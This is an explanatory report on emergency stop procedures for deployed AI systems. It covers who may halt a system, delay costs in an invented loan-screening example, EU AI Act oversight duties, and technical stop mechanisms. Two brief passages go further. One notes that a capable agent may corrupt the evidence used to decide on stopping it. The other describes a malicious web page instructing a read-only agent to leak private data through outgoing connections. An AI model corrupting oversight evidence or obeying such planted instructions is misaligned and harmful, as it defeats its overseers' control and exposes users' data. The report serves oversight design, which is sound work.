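# Break-glass stop procedures for AI systems: who may halt a system, and what delay costs

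## What a break-glass stop is

A break-glass stop is an emergency halt of an AI system that an authorised person can trigger at once, outside the normal approval process, and must account for afterwards. It applies to systems already in use, such as those that sort job applications or loan requests, and agents, which pursue a task over several steps using tools such as email, code or payment services. An organisation can normally switch off any of these through a request, a review and an agreed time. The break-glass stop is for cases where the system would keep doing harm while the request was being reviewed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a means of interrupting the systems subject to the Act's strictest duties, but leaves open who may use it. The people who run or watch a system day to day (its operating staff) may hold stop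 authority, the recognised right to halt the system without asking anyone first, or they may have to go to a manager first.

### The phrase and its other meaning

The name comes from the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. Breaking the glass takes a deliberate act but no key or permission, and the broken pane shows afterwards that somebody did it. Computing borrowed the phrase for emergency access. Haber and Hibbert (2018), in *Break Glass*, define it as checking out the password of a system account for a person to use in an emergency, when the normal ways in have failed. Microsoft advises organisations that use its Entra sign-in service to keep at least two highly privileged emergency accounts, not assigned to any individual, in case the normal administrator accounts stop working. In health care, a clinician whose patient is unconscious can override the limits on who may open a record. According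 to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the clinician must state a justification, and the override is logged automatically and reviewed later.

All of this is break-glass access, which gives people powers they normally lack so that work can continue. A break-glass stop halts the work instead. Buildings have both kinds. The red box sounds an alarm, and the University of Manchester's *Fire Safety* (2007) explains that a green one lets people leaving in an emergency release a magnetic door lock that has stuck shut.

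Writers on AI agents also use "break-glass" for access, which is easy to confuse with a stop. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) presents software that stands between AI agents and the systems they change, and blocks any agent's action that lacks a valid certificate. Its "break-glass override" does the opposite of a stop, since it lets a human push a change through by signing an emergency request, with an alert and a permanent record.

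Advice about emergency access also transfers poorly to stop controls. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends that several authorised people approve each emergency request and that the extra privileges expire after a very short period. The concern is that an attacker who steals a standing emergency account can do everything the account can do. An attacker who gets hold of a stop control can only halt the system, which may be serious but is a narrower danger. Waiting for several approvers would also delay a stop that is meant to be fast.

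The duty to account for use afterwards does carry over, and Norwegian hospital records show why somebody has to read the logs. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in which 12,298 health workers, about 45% of the system's users, had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, so emergency access had become routine. A stop is probably less tempting to use, because halting a system creates more work for the clerk who does it, whereas overriding a lock lets a clinician keep working.

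### The parts of a stop

Suppose that a bank's loan-screening system decides 10 applications a minute, and that a clerk who watches the results suspects a fault is making it wrongly reject 2 of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Standard Intelligence, in undated advice on complying with the AI Act, lists four things that a break-glass procedure must specify: a technical mechanism, the immediate actions, a chain of notification and the criteria for resuming. These apply only after somebody has decided to act, so a full account has to start earlier, with a sign of harm. In the bank, the sign is a run of rejected applicants with steady incomes and no missed payments. It has to reach a person with stop authority, who is the clerk herself if the bank has given it to her. She then needs a working control, such as a stop button on the screen where she reviews decisions.

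Pressing the button should bring the system to a safe state, in which it does no further harm and the halt itself creates no new danger. For the bank, this means the system issues no more decisions and waiting applications stay in a queue, without being lost or automatically rejected when a timer runs out. A fallback, perhaps clerks deciding by hand, handles the work in the meantime. Notices go to the engineers who must find the fault and the managers responsible for the service. Restart conditions set out what someone must show, and who must agree, before the system runs again.

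Some machines are easier to bring to a safe state than others. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, contrasts an escalator, which a bystander can usually stop without adding to the danger, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controlled. He also points out that halting a system does not undo what it has already done. The applicants whom the loan system rejected before the clerk pressed the button stay rejected until someone reopens their files.

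Stopping a system is different from overriding one of its outputs. A clerk who overrides a rejection changes it to an approval, and the system moves on to the next application. Perez cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who consider a human "in the loop" if she can intervene in an individual decision. They mention that an overseer may also have a duty to halt the whole operation. An override suits an isolated mistake. If a fault wrongly rejected 2 people a minute, the clerk would have to find them among 10 decisions a minute for as long as the fault lasted, and the overrides would not remove its cause. But a mistaken stop delays everybody in the queue, not just the one applicant a mistaken override would affect. Several overrides in a row for the same reason suggest that the system is at fault and that a stop is worth considering.

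### Missed stops and wrong stops

A stop procedure can fail in two ways. A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that is causing harm, or a halt that comes too late. A wrong stop is a halt that turns out to have been unnecessary, whether or not the person acted in good faith.

Perez finds both in the red button beside an escalator. Making the button conspicuous makes both rescue and mischief easier. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, in Somerville near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders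 fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing it had caught.

Boston had the same argument about fire alarms in the nineteenth century. According to NFPA Journal (2021), the city kept its first street alarm boxes locked to prevent false alarms, and gave keys to the police and to "responsible" persons nearby. Anyone else who saw a fire had to find a key-holder. The Boston Fire Historical Society's *Fire Alarm Hardware* dates this arrangement to the 1850s through the 1870s, after which the city unlocked the boxes and fitted a hook that any passer-by could pull. False alarms remain a heavy burden on fire services. Security Today's *Reducing False Alarms* (2022) reports that American fire departments answered 2,889,000 of them in 2018. Only 171,500 of these, about 6%, were malicious, so penalties for pranks could not have prevented the rest.

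Reducing one error increases the other, because the same uncertain evidence has to guard against both. Suppose the loan system normally rejects 3 applicants in 10 and the fault would raise that to 5 in 10. The clerk looks at the last 20 decisions, which are too few for any cut-off to make both errors rare. A healthy system would reject 6 of the 20 on average and a faulty one 10, but both counts vary by chance. If each applicant is independent of the others and she stops the system at 8 or more rejections, she will halt a healthy system 23% of the time and miss a real fault 13% of the time. If she waits for 10 or more, wrong stops fall to 5% and missed stops rise to 41%.

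With 100 decisions and a cut-off of 40 rejections, her chance of making each error drops to about 2%. But collecting 100 decisions takes ten minutes instead of two, and in the extra eight minutes a faulty system wrongly rejects 16 more people, which is the same harm a missed stop causes, on a smaller scale. Where to set the cut-off depends on how much harm each error does, and that can differ a great deal from one system to another.

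### Where the time goes

The time from the start of a fault to the halt has four components, which add up:

time to halt = noticing + deciding + obtaining approval + taking effect

The third of these is the approval delay, the time between a person wanting to stop the system and someone with authority agreeing. With invented durations for the bank, and 2 wrong rejections a minute, the sum looks like this:

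| Component | What happens | Minutes | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The clerk sees that good applicants are failing | 10 | 20 |
| Deciding | She checks some files and concludes that the system should stop | 5 | 10 |
| Obtaining approval | She finds a manager, explains, and waits for an answer | 30 | 60 |
| Taking effect | The system stops issuing decisions | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 46 | 92 |

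Giving the clerk stop authority removes the third row and leaves 16 minutes and 32 wrong rejections. It does not shorten the ten minutes before she noticed. It might lengthen the time in the second row, if a clerk who alone must answer for the halt takes longer to decide.

Real delays are harder to divide by cause than invented ones. In the Great Boston Fire of 9 November 1872, people first saw flames at 7:08 or 7:10 in the evening and the first alarm went in at 7:24, according to a report that US Deadly Events reproduces in *1872 — Nov 9-10, Conflagration (“Great Boston Fire of 1872”), Boston, MA*. The times rest partly on two Charlestown policemen who saw the blaze from a bridge and checked a depot clock. The reason for the delay is less certain. The Boston Public Library lists among the causes that the public did not know where the alarm boxes were or could not get into them. Mass Moments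 gives a different explanation: spectators watched because they assumed someone else had already called the fire department. Locked boxes are a form of approval delay, but unlocking them would not have fixed the spectators' failure to decide.

The account in NFPA Journal does not establish how much the lock delayed the alarm. A patrolman, John Page, heard shouts of "fire" when he was near Box 52 and quickly opened it with his own key, so the lock barely delayed him. Any longer delay would have come earlier, when bystanders had no keys, and we can't know how many of them would have pulled a hook if there had been one.

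Anyone at Davis station could press the stop button without approval, but the delay still ran past twenty minutes. After McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, somebody used the stop within about two minutes, Perez reports. One incident is weak evidence, and the publicity around the death may have helped as much as the campaign, but it suggests that people can decide faster even when the rules on who may act stay the same.

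### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" misleads because it casts the problem as one of engineering, when a working switch settles only part of it. He breaks any arrangement for stopping into four questions. In plain words they are what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. (His own terms are technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.)

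An escalator's emergency button stops the whole machine. Anyone present may press it, the danger is in plain view, and ordinary people know enough to judge it. Stopping a train is more complicated. A passenger may pull the alarm, but the driver and controllers have to coordinate the halt with the trains behind and around it, so the passenger's knowledge and the professionals' both count. Perez argues that with AI agents it becomes doubtful what a stop halts, who may use it, how visible the danger is and who knows enough to judge it. The developer, the organisation using the agent and the company running the infrastructure can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. The regulated company largely judges the evidence itself, and a capable agent may corrupt that evidence. Knowledge of the harm is scattered among people who have no established way of combining it.

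The loan-screening system is a simpler case because the bank can halt all of it and can name who may do so. The bank must still decide what evidence justifies a halt, and the clerk and the engineer know different things. The clerk can see from the applicants' files that the rejections make no sense. The engineer knows whether anyone changed the software that morning and could run a test in an hour. If the bank's rules accept only the engineer's test as grounds for a halt, the clerk can never justify one from the files, even though she has a stop button and the authority to press it.

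## What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act limits how freely a bank in the European Union can decide who may stop an AI system that screens loan applicants. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so its strictest duties for permitted uses apply. These duties fall on the system's provider and its deployer. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If the bank buys its screening system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

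A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists ways this can happen, including creating an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs, putting its own name and trade mark on another firm's high-risk system, and substantially modifying such a system. A bank that rebrands another firm's high-risk system would therefore take on the provider's duty to build a stop.

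A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a clerk checks every decision. In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose.

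### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for systems listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

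Loan screening comes under the earlier date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The Omnibus clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2), so a bank that installs its system before December 2027 should check whether the grace period applies. The Commission's timeline has no separate entry for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. That duty covers only high-risk systems, so it presumably begins at the same time as the other duties for those systems.

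### What the provider must build

Article 14 makes the stop part of a wider duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, so a loan system can create such a risk without physically injuring anyone.

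Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A stop could therefore be a button in the software or a written procedure for the bank's staff to disconnect the system from the queue of applications.

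Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

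The first three abilities help an overseer notice a fault and decide what to do about it, and point (e) gives her a control that takes effect. Together they cover three of the four components of the time to halt. The fourth is the approval delay, which the list doesn't limit because it doesn't mention approval.

Point (e) also leaves the form of the stop open, since a "similar procedure" need not involve a button. A provider could argue that a way to intervene is enough, because the text joins intervening and interrupting with "or", although the natural reading is that overseers need a way to halt the whole system. Article 14 does not define a safe state or set a time within which the halt must take effect.

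The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" comes before point (a), so it qualifies every ability that overseers must have, including the ability to stop the system. A broad reading would let a provider leave out any ability that does not suit its product. Under a narrower reading, every high-risk system needs some way to halt, and the phrase affects only the form and complexity of that mechanism. The narrower reading fits better with paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight of every high-risk system without any such qualification.

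The phrase matters most where stopping is itself dangerous. If an AI system controls pressure in a chemical plant, its provider can fairly argue that a staged shutdown is appropriate and an instant one is not. If a system only gives advice, such as a ranked list of job applicants, a recruiter can ignore the list under point (d) and get almost the same result as a halt. The loan system's supplier can make neither argument, because a halt causes delay but little danger and the system issues decisions by itself. A control that stops new decisions should also be cheap to build.

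### What the deployer must do

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. In the May 2026 wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, paragraph 1 requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions for use. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people. Paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

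Paragraph 5 comes closest to imposing a duty to stop. Deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the rules), and suspend use. They do not have to prove the fault first, because neither "reason to consider" nor "may" requires certainty.

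The EU AI Act is unclear about how quickly use of a dangerous system must be suspended, and it sets no limit in minutes or hours. The words "without undue delay" come before the duty to inform, and the duty to suspend follows separately with no time limit of its own. A court would probably expect suspension to be at least as prompt as notification, since it would make little sense to require prompt notice of a danger but allow a slow halt.

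Article 26 also leaves unclear when the duty starts, because the deployer is the bank but the person who sees the fault is a clerk. Suppose the clerk has good grounds after fifteen minutes to think the system is turning down sound applicants, then spends the next half hour looking for a manager. If her knowledge counts as the bank's, the bank is already under a duty to suspend during that half hour. If only a manager's knowledge counts, the duty starts when she finds one. A cautious bank would assume that the clerk's knowledge is enough.

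If EU financial services law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, complying with those governance rules counts as fulfilling "the monitoring obligation" in paragraph 5. The exception mentions only monitoring. The duties to suspend and to inform are separate, although they appear in the same subparagraph as the monitoring duty, so the better reading is that they still bind the institution.

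### Correction and reporting by the provider

Suspending the system at one bank does not protect the supplier's other customers. If the fault arrived in a software update, every bank that installed the update may have it. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to consider that a system it has sold does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

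Article 20 requires these steps only when the system fails to conform to the Act. When a provider learns that a system presents a risk, the article expressly requires it to investigate the causes immediately, with any deployer that reported the risk, and to inform the authorities. A system might in principle conform to the Act and still create a risk. In that case the bank would have to suspend its own use, but Article 20 would not clearly oblige the supplier to disable the system everywhere.

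Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the incident and the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The deadline is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

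These limits are far too long for reporting to work as a stop procedure. At 2 wrong rejections a minute, a loan system running day and night would wrongly reject 43,200 people in 15 days. The authority then has seven more days to take appropriate measures. Wrong rejections might not even count as a serious incident if they affected applicants at random and infringed no fundamental right, though the case for reporting would be much stronger if they fell mostly on one ethnic group.

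Article 73 limits what people may do once the system has stopped. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A plain halt is unlikely to break this rule, but rushing out a repair or restarting the system with new settings to see what happens might. Article 26(6) also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The bank will need those logs to find the applicants it wrongly turned down.

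A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties under Article 73. The Commission was due to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice announced a draft on 26 September. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a provider counts as out of reach if it does not answer within 24 hours. So if a bank discovers a serious incident on a Friday evening and the provider's office is closed for the weekend, the bank would have to take over the reporting from Saturday evening.

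### Whether the Act settles who may stop

None of these articles states who may press the stop button, or whether that person must first ask a manager. One view is that Articles 14 and 26 together answer the question. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the authority necessary for oversight, and Article 14(4) requires that they be able to interrupt the system. An overseer who needs a manager's agreement can only request a stop. On this view, a bank that names the clerk as its overseer must also give her the authority to stop the system without a manager's approval.

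Article 14(5) lends this view some support. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border work, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. "Authority" there must mean the power to confirm the match oneself. Article 26(2) uses nearly the same phrase, so its "authority" probably also means more than the power to ask somebody else.

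Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, also suggests that the overseer decides when to intervene, since it describes mechanisms to help the person assigned to oversight make that decision. Andrews describes these mechanisms in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* but attributes them to Article 14 rather than the recital. A recital can guide the interpretation of a law without creating a duty of its own.

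Perez quotes point (e) of Article 14(4) as an example of a stop requirement and argues that such requirements rarely have enough detail to settle who may stop the system, when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. From a review of roughly 130 sources, he concludes that legal work on stopping lags behind the engineering. His sources include a chapter by Melanie Fink on Article 14 and a 2023 article by Lena Enqvist on human oversight in the Act, subtitled "What, When and by Whom?". In his view, scholars of oversight study the roles people play in automated decisions but do not treat the authority to stop as something the law has to design.

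The text gives Perez's view considerable support. Article 14(4) binds the provider, and a software firm can supply a stop button without controlling which of the bank's employees may press it. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own activities. The drafters also specified who decides in some other situations, but set no comparable rule for an ordinary stop. Article 14(5) sets a minimum of two people. Article 26(10) generally requires authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to search recorded images for a suspect or convicted offender, and the police must stop that use immediately if authorisation is refused.

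The two views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different choices. Article 26(2) seems to require that whoever the bank names as overseer can halt the system without asking, but it does not require the bank to name the clerk. The bank could make a manager the overseer and have the clerk only report problems, and the half hour of approval delay would remain.

If a bank gives stop authority to a manager who rarely looks at the system's results and takes thirty minutes to find, that manager is hardly overseeing the system "effectively", as Article 14(1) puts it, or monitoring it for faults. The Act therefore favours giving stop authority to somebody close to the work, though it does not say that operating staff must have it. No court has ruled on a breach, because the duties do not yet apply.

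### Advice that the Act does not contain

Compliance guides are often more definite than the law. Standard Intelligence's four requirements for a break-glass procedure are sensible, but Article 14 contains only one of them, the technical mechanism. Some of the notification duties come from Articles 20, 26 and 73. None of the four articles sets criteria for a deployer to resume using a system it has suspended.

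A paraphrase can also misstate when a duty begins. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations and what enterprises must do* advises deployers to suspend use where deployment "poses an unacceptable risk", but Article 26(5) requires them to suspend use when they have reason to consider that the system may present a risk. A clerk who followed the guide might wait for proof that the loan system was harmful, although under the Act she could act on the pattern she had seen in the files.

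Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide* describes a "minimum operator file" with five parts, including an oversight register and an incident protocol. Article 26 does not list such a file, though it might help a bank show that it had complied.

The European Commission's short summary above the text of Article 14 covers monitoring, interpreting and overriding the system, but not stopping it. Its summary of Article 26 mentions informing providers and authorities of risks but omits the duty to suspend use. The Commission warns that the summaries are not legally binding.

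### Guidelines and the draft standard

The European Commission's guidelines do not yet fill the gap. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate guidance on complying with the duties will follow. The classification draft arrived more than three months after its deadline of 2 February 2026. Comments closed on 23 June, and the Commission's date for finalising the draft was unclear when it appeared, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

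A technical standard on human oversight may become more useful to suppliers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards to turn the Act's general duties into specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. In mid-November, DIN's project page still listed only the draft.

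The draft's table of contents lists a section on the "reaction timeframe", which Article 14 does not specify, and another on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It also lists separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for the transition to a safe state. No heading refers to approval or to who in the deployer's organisation may order a halt.

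The final standard may not settle that question either, because it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It could still affect deployers indirectly. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists what providers should include in the instructions for use, such as organisational measures and the competence that the deployer's designated people need. If the instructions specified who must be able to stop the system, Article 26(1) would require deployers to follow them.

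### The bank and its supplier

The loan-screening bank and its supplier would share the work roughly as follows.

| Question | What the supplier must provide | What the bank must decide |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system halt? | A stop button or similar procedure that ends in a safe state | Where staff can reach the control, and who covers evenings and weekends |
| Who may halt it? | A control that the bank's overseers can use | Whether the overseers include clerks or only managers |
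| What justifies a halt? | Information that lets overseers spot faults and interpret results | How many doubtful rejections are enough, within the duty to suspend |
| What happens to waiting applicants? | A halt that does not itself reject them or lose their files | Who decides their cases, and how fast |
| When does the system run again? | Correction of any failure to conform to the Act | What tests it wants, and who must agree |

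The bank should choose its overseers before it signs the contract. If the supplier builds a stop that works only with a manager's password, and the bank later names a clerk as overseer, the clerk cannot interrupt the system as Article 14(4) intends. If the supplier's instructions instead require that the person reviewing decisions be able to halt the system alone, a bank that insists on a manager's approval departs from them.

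The bank will have to put some of its choices in writing, because Article 27 requires certain deployers, including those that use AI to assess creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance arrangements (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. If the bank's description is detailed enough, the authority could then see who at the bank may stop the system. But Article 27 requires only a description, so a bank could comply even if every clerk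 had to ask a manager before stopping the system.

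## How a running AI system is brought to a safe halt

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk AI system be able to halt in a safe state, but does not describe how it should reach that state. In the loan-screening system, at least three programs have to respond when the clerk presses the stop button. A web app receives loan applications and shows the results to clerks. It sends each application as a request to the inference service, which runs the AI model and returns a decision. A mailing program then sends the decision to the applicant. (This layout is invented, like the bank's numbers.) If the inference service stops but the mailing program does not, rejections keep going out after the halt.

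### From the button to the queue

One way to build the stop is with a feature flag, a setting stored outside a program that changes what the program does without anyone rewriting its code. Standard Intelligence describes a flag named "system-active", normally set to "true", that the inference service checks before each request. Pressing the stop button changes the flag to "false", and the service then answers every new request with a notice that it is suspended. The change reaches servers around the world within seconds, and a log records who made it and when.

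*In-Application Stop Button*, a short undated specification, adds that the button must be easy to see, not buried in a menu, and must work whatever state the system is in. The log should also record the case the clerk was viewing, so that engineers have somewhere to start looking for the fault.

A flag takes effect only when the software checks it. Suppose the bank sends 500 applications to the inference service overnight as a single request. If the service checks the flag once per request, a clerk who presses the button just after the batch starts will not stop it. At 10 applications a minute, the batch will run for another 50 minutes and wrongly reject 100 people. Checking the flag before each application would stop the batch almost at once.

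The bank also has to decide what the service does when it cannot read the flag, for example during a network failure. If the service keeps using the last value it read, the clerk's stop may never reach it. If it refuses all requests, lending halts every time the flag store fails. Because a halt in loan screening mostly causes delay, the bank could reasonably have the service refuse requests after about a minute without reaching the flag store.

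### Finishing or dropping the work in progress

When the clerk presses the button, the service has already started on some applications. Standard Intelligence recommends finishing them, which engineers call draining, because dropping them could lose data. How much work this involves depends on how fast requests arrive and how long each one takes:

requests in progress = requests arriving per minute × minutes per request

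If 10 loan applications arrive per minute and each takes half a minute, the service has 10 × 0.5 = 5 in progress on average. The fault wrongly rejects 2 in 10, so finishing these five adds one wrong rejection on average.

The bank can avoid even that one by holding pending decisions, which Standard Intelligence's guide also lists among its immediate actions. The service finishes its calculations, but the results go into a queue and the mailing program sends nothing. Clerks can then check the five decisions before any applicant hears of them. This works because a loan decision harms the applicant only when the bank acts on it or sends it out.

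Finishing is also the better choice when stopping partway would leave records inconsistent. Suppose approving a loan means reserving the money and then entering the loan under the customer's name. If the service stops between these steps, the bank has set money aside for a loan that is not on its books. Somebody has to find the mismatch later, which may be hard.

Draining, which lets requests in progress finish, prolongs the harm when those requests act on the world or take a long time. If an agent needed 40 minutes for each task and 10 new tasks arrived each minute, 400 would be in progress when somebody pressed the stop button, and a fault affecting 2 in 10 would spoil 80 of them. In such cases, engineers should set a time limit. The system could finish what it can within ten seconds, drop the rest, and record how far each task had got so that staff can clear up.

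### A second way to stop it

A stop button on the clerk's screen does not work if the screen has frozen. Standard Intelligence therefore recommends a second mechanism in the infrastructure, the servers and cloud services that run the application. This mechanism either reduces the number of running copies of the inference service to zero or disables the endpoint, the network address where the model receives requests. Its control is hosted separately, so it still works if the application crashes or is taken over by an attacker.

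A feature flag only partly separates the stop from the application's own code, although the same guide argues that the flag already keeps the two separate. The flag may be stored elsewhere, but the inference service still has to read and act on it, and a programming error in that check would prevent the stop. Shutting down the servers does not depend on the check.

The two mechanisms need to be independent in practice. Suppose each fails 1 time in 20. If the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 400. But if staff reach both controls through the same sign-in service, and that service is down 1 time in 50, both fail at least eight times as often. The bank could keep a separate emergency account for the server control, like those Microsoft recommends for administrators.

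Each mechanism leaves different things running:

| Mechanism | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button and flag | New requests to the inference service | The servers, any job that does not check the flag, and letters waiting in the mailing program |
| Shutting down the servers or the endpoint | Every use of that copy of the model | The web application, the mailing program, automatic timers, and copies of the model elsewhere |

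Shutting down the servers, as in the second row, can reject everyone in the queue. A service stopped by the flag replies that it is suspended, but a server that is off does not reply, and this causes rejections if the web application treats five minutes without a reply as a failed application. The web application should instead treat no reply as "hold".

Shutting down servers is not always instant or lasting. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, by default gives a program 30 seconds to finish before forcing it to close. Organisations also often run automation that restarts copies of a service that stop, so whoever builds the shutdown has to make it switch off that automation too.

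Standard Intelligence also counts a documented process for contacting the engineering team outside business hours as a technical mechanism. This is weaker than a control that staff can use themselves. A clerk who sees the fault at 3 a.m. has to wake somebody, explain the problem and wait for that person to log in. If that takes twenty minutes, the system wrongly rejects another 40 people, even though nobody has refused her permission to stop it.

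### Halting only part of the system

A full halt sends all 10 applications a minute to the queue, but a narrower halt might do less damage. With the fault present, the system approves 5 applicants a minute and rejects 5, of whom 2 should have been approved. If the bank halts only the rejections, the approvals still go out and clerks have half as many cases to decide.

The bank may have misjudged how far the fault extends. The clerk noticed the wrong rejections because she saw good applicants being rejected. The same fault might also be approving people who cannot repay, and she would not see that until they missed payments months later. A narrow halt is safe only if somebody knows what the fault affects. If nobody does, it is better to halt everything and then reopen the parts engineers have checked.

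The bank could also halt the system for one group of customers. This makes sense if the group shares the cause of the problem, such as applicants whose credit records come from a supplier that has just changed its data format. Halting the system only for the ethnic group with the most wrong rejections would be a poor idea, because those applicants would wait longer than everyone else and the fault might still affect others.

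A partial halt also depends on how the system can already sort its users or tasks. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, Perez reports, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It could separate requests by subject, because Fable 5 already had classifiers that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An organisation that may want to halt a single function or customer group has to build in a way to separate it beforehand.

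Another option is read-only operation, in which the system can read data but not change anything. The loan system could keep scoring applications without issuing decisions, so that engineers could compare its scores with the clerks' judgments. The clerks should not see the scores while they decide, because automation bias could lead them to repeat the system's errors.

An agent limited to read-only operation can still cause harm. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that an agent can leak private information without write permission if it can see the information, read outside material and make outgoing connections. A malicious web page can instruct it to include the information in the next address it visits. Merely opening a web page can also trigger a confirmation or a password reset. To stop a leak, staff have to restrict the agent's outgoing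 connections as well as its permission to change files.

### What machine-safety standards mean by a stop

Engineers who design factory machines have already had to define what counts as stopping. Two international standards cover the subject, and Perez cites both in connection with simple stops such as the escalator's. IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. ISO 13850 sets out how an emergency stop should work. Neither covers loan software, but the categories compare quite well:

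| Stop category | On a machine | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts at once | Shut down the servers without waiting |
| 1 | Bring the parts to a controlled stop under power, then cut the power | Finish the requests in progress, then shut down the servers |
| 2 | Bring the parts to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Set the flag and leave the servers running |

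A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, but it is not the safest choice for every machine. Cutting power to a circular saw leaves the blade spinning until friction stops it, whereas a powered brake could stop it sooner. A crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power goes off. The designer has to work out what each part will do without power before choosing a stop category.

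ISO 13850 allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so a fault in its controls could set it moving again. By the same reasoning, setting a flag is not enough for a break-glass stop, because the inference service is still running and one wrong setting would bring it back. But shutting the servers down may erase temporary records that engineers need to find the fault, which is a reason to leave them on for a while. A sensible compromise is to set the flag at once, copy the records, and then shut the servers down. If decisions are still going out after the flag changes, stopping them matters more than keeping the records.

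ISO 13850 requires a machine's emergency stop to be available at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. Someone must reset the stop deliberately, and the reset must allow a restart without triggering it. A simple feature flag breaks the reset rule, because changing "system-active" back to "true" clears the stop and restarts the system in one step. Two separate settings would fix this, one to clear the emergency stop and one to start the service.

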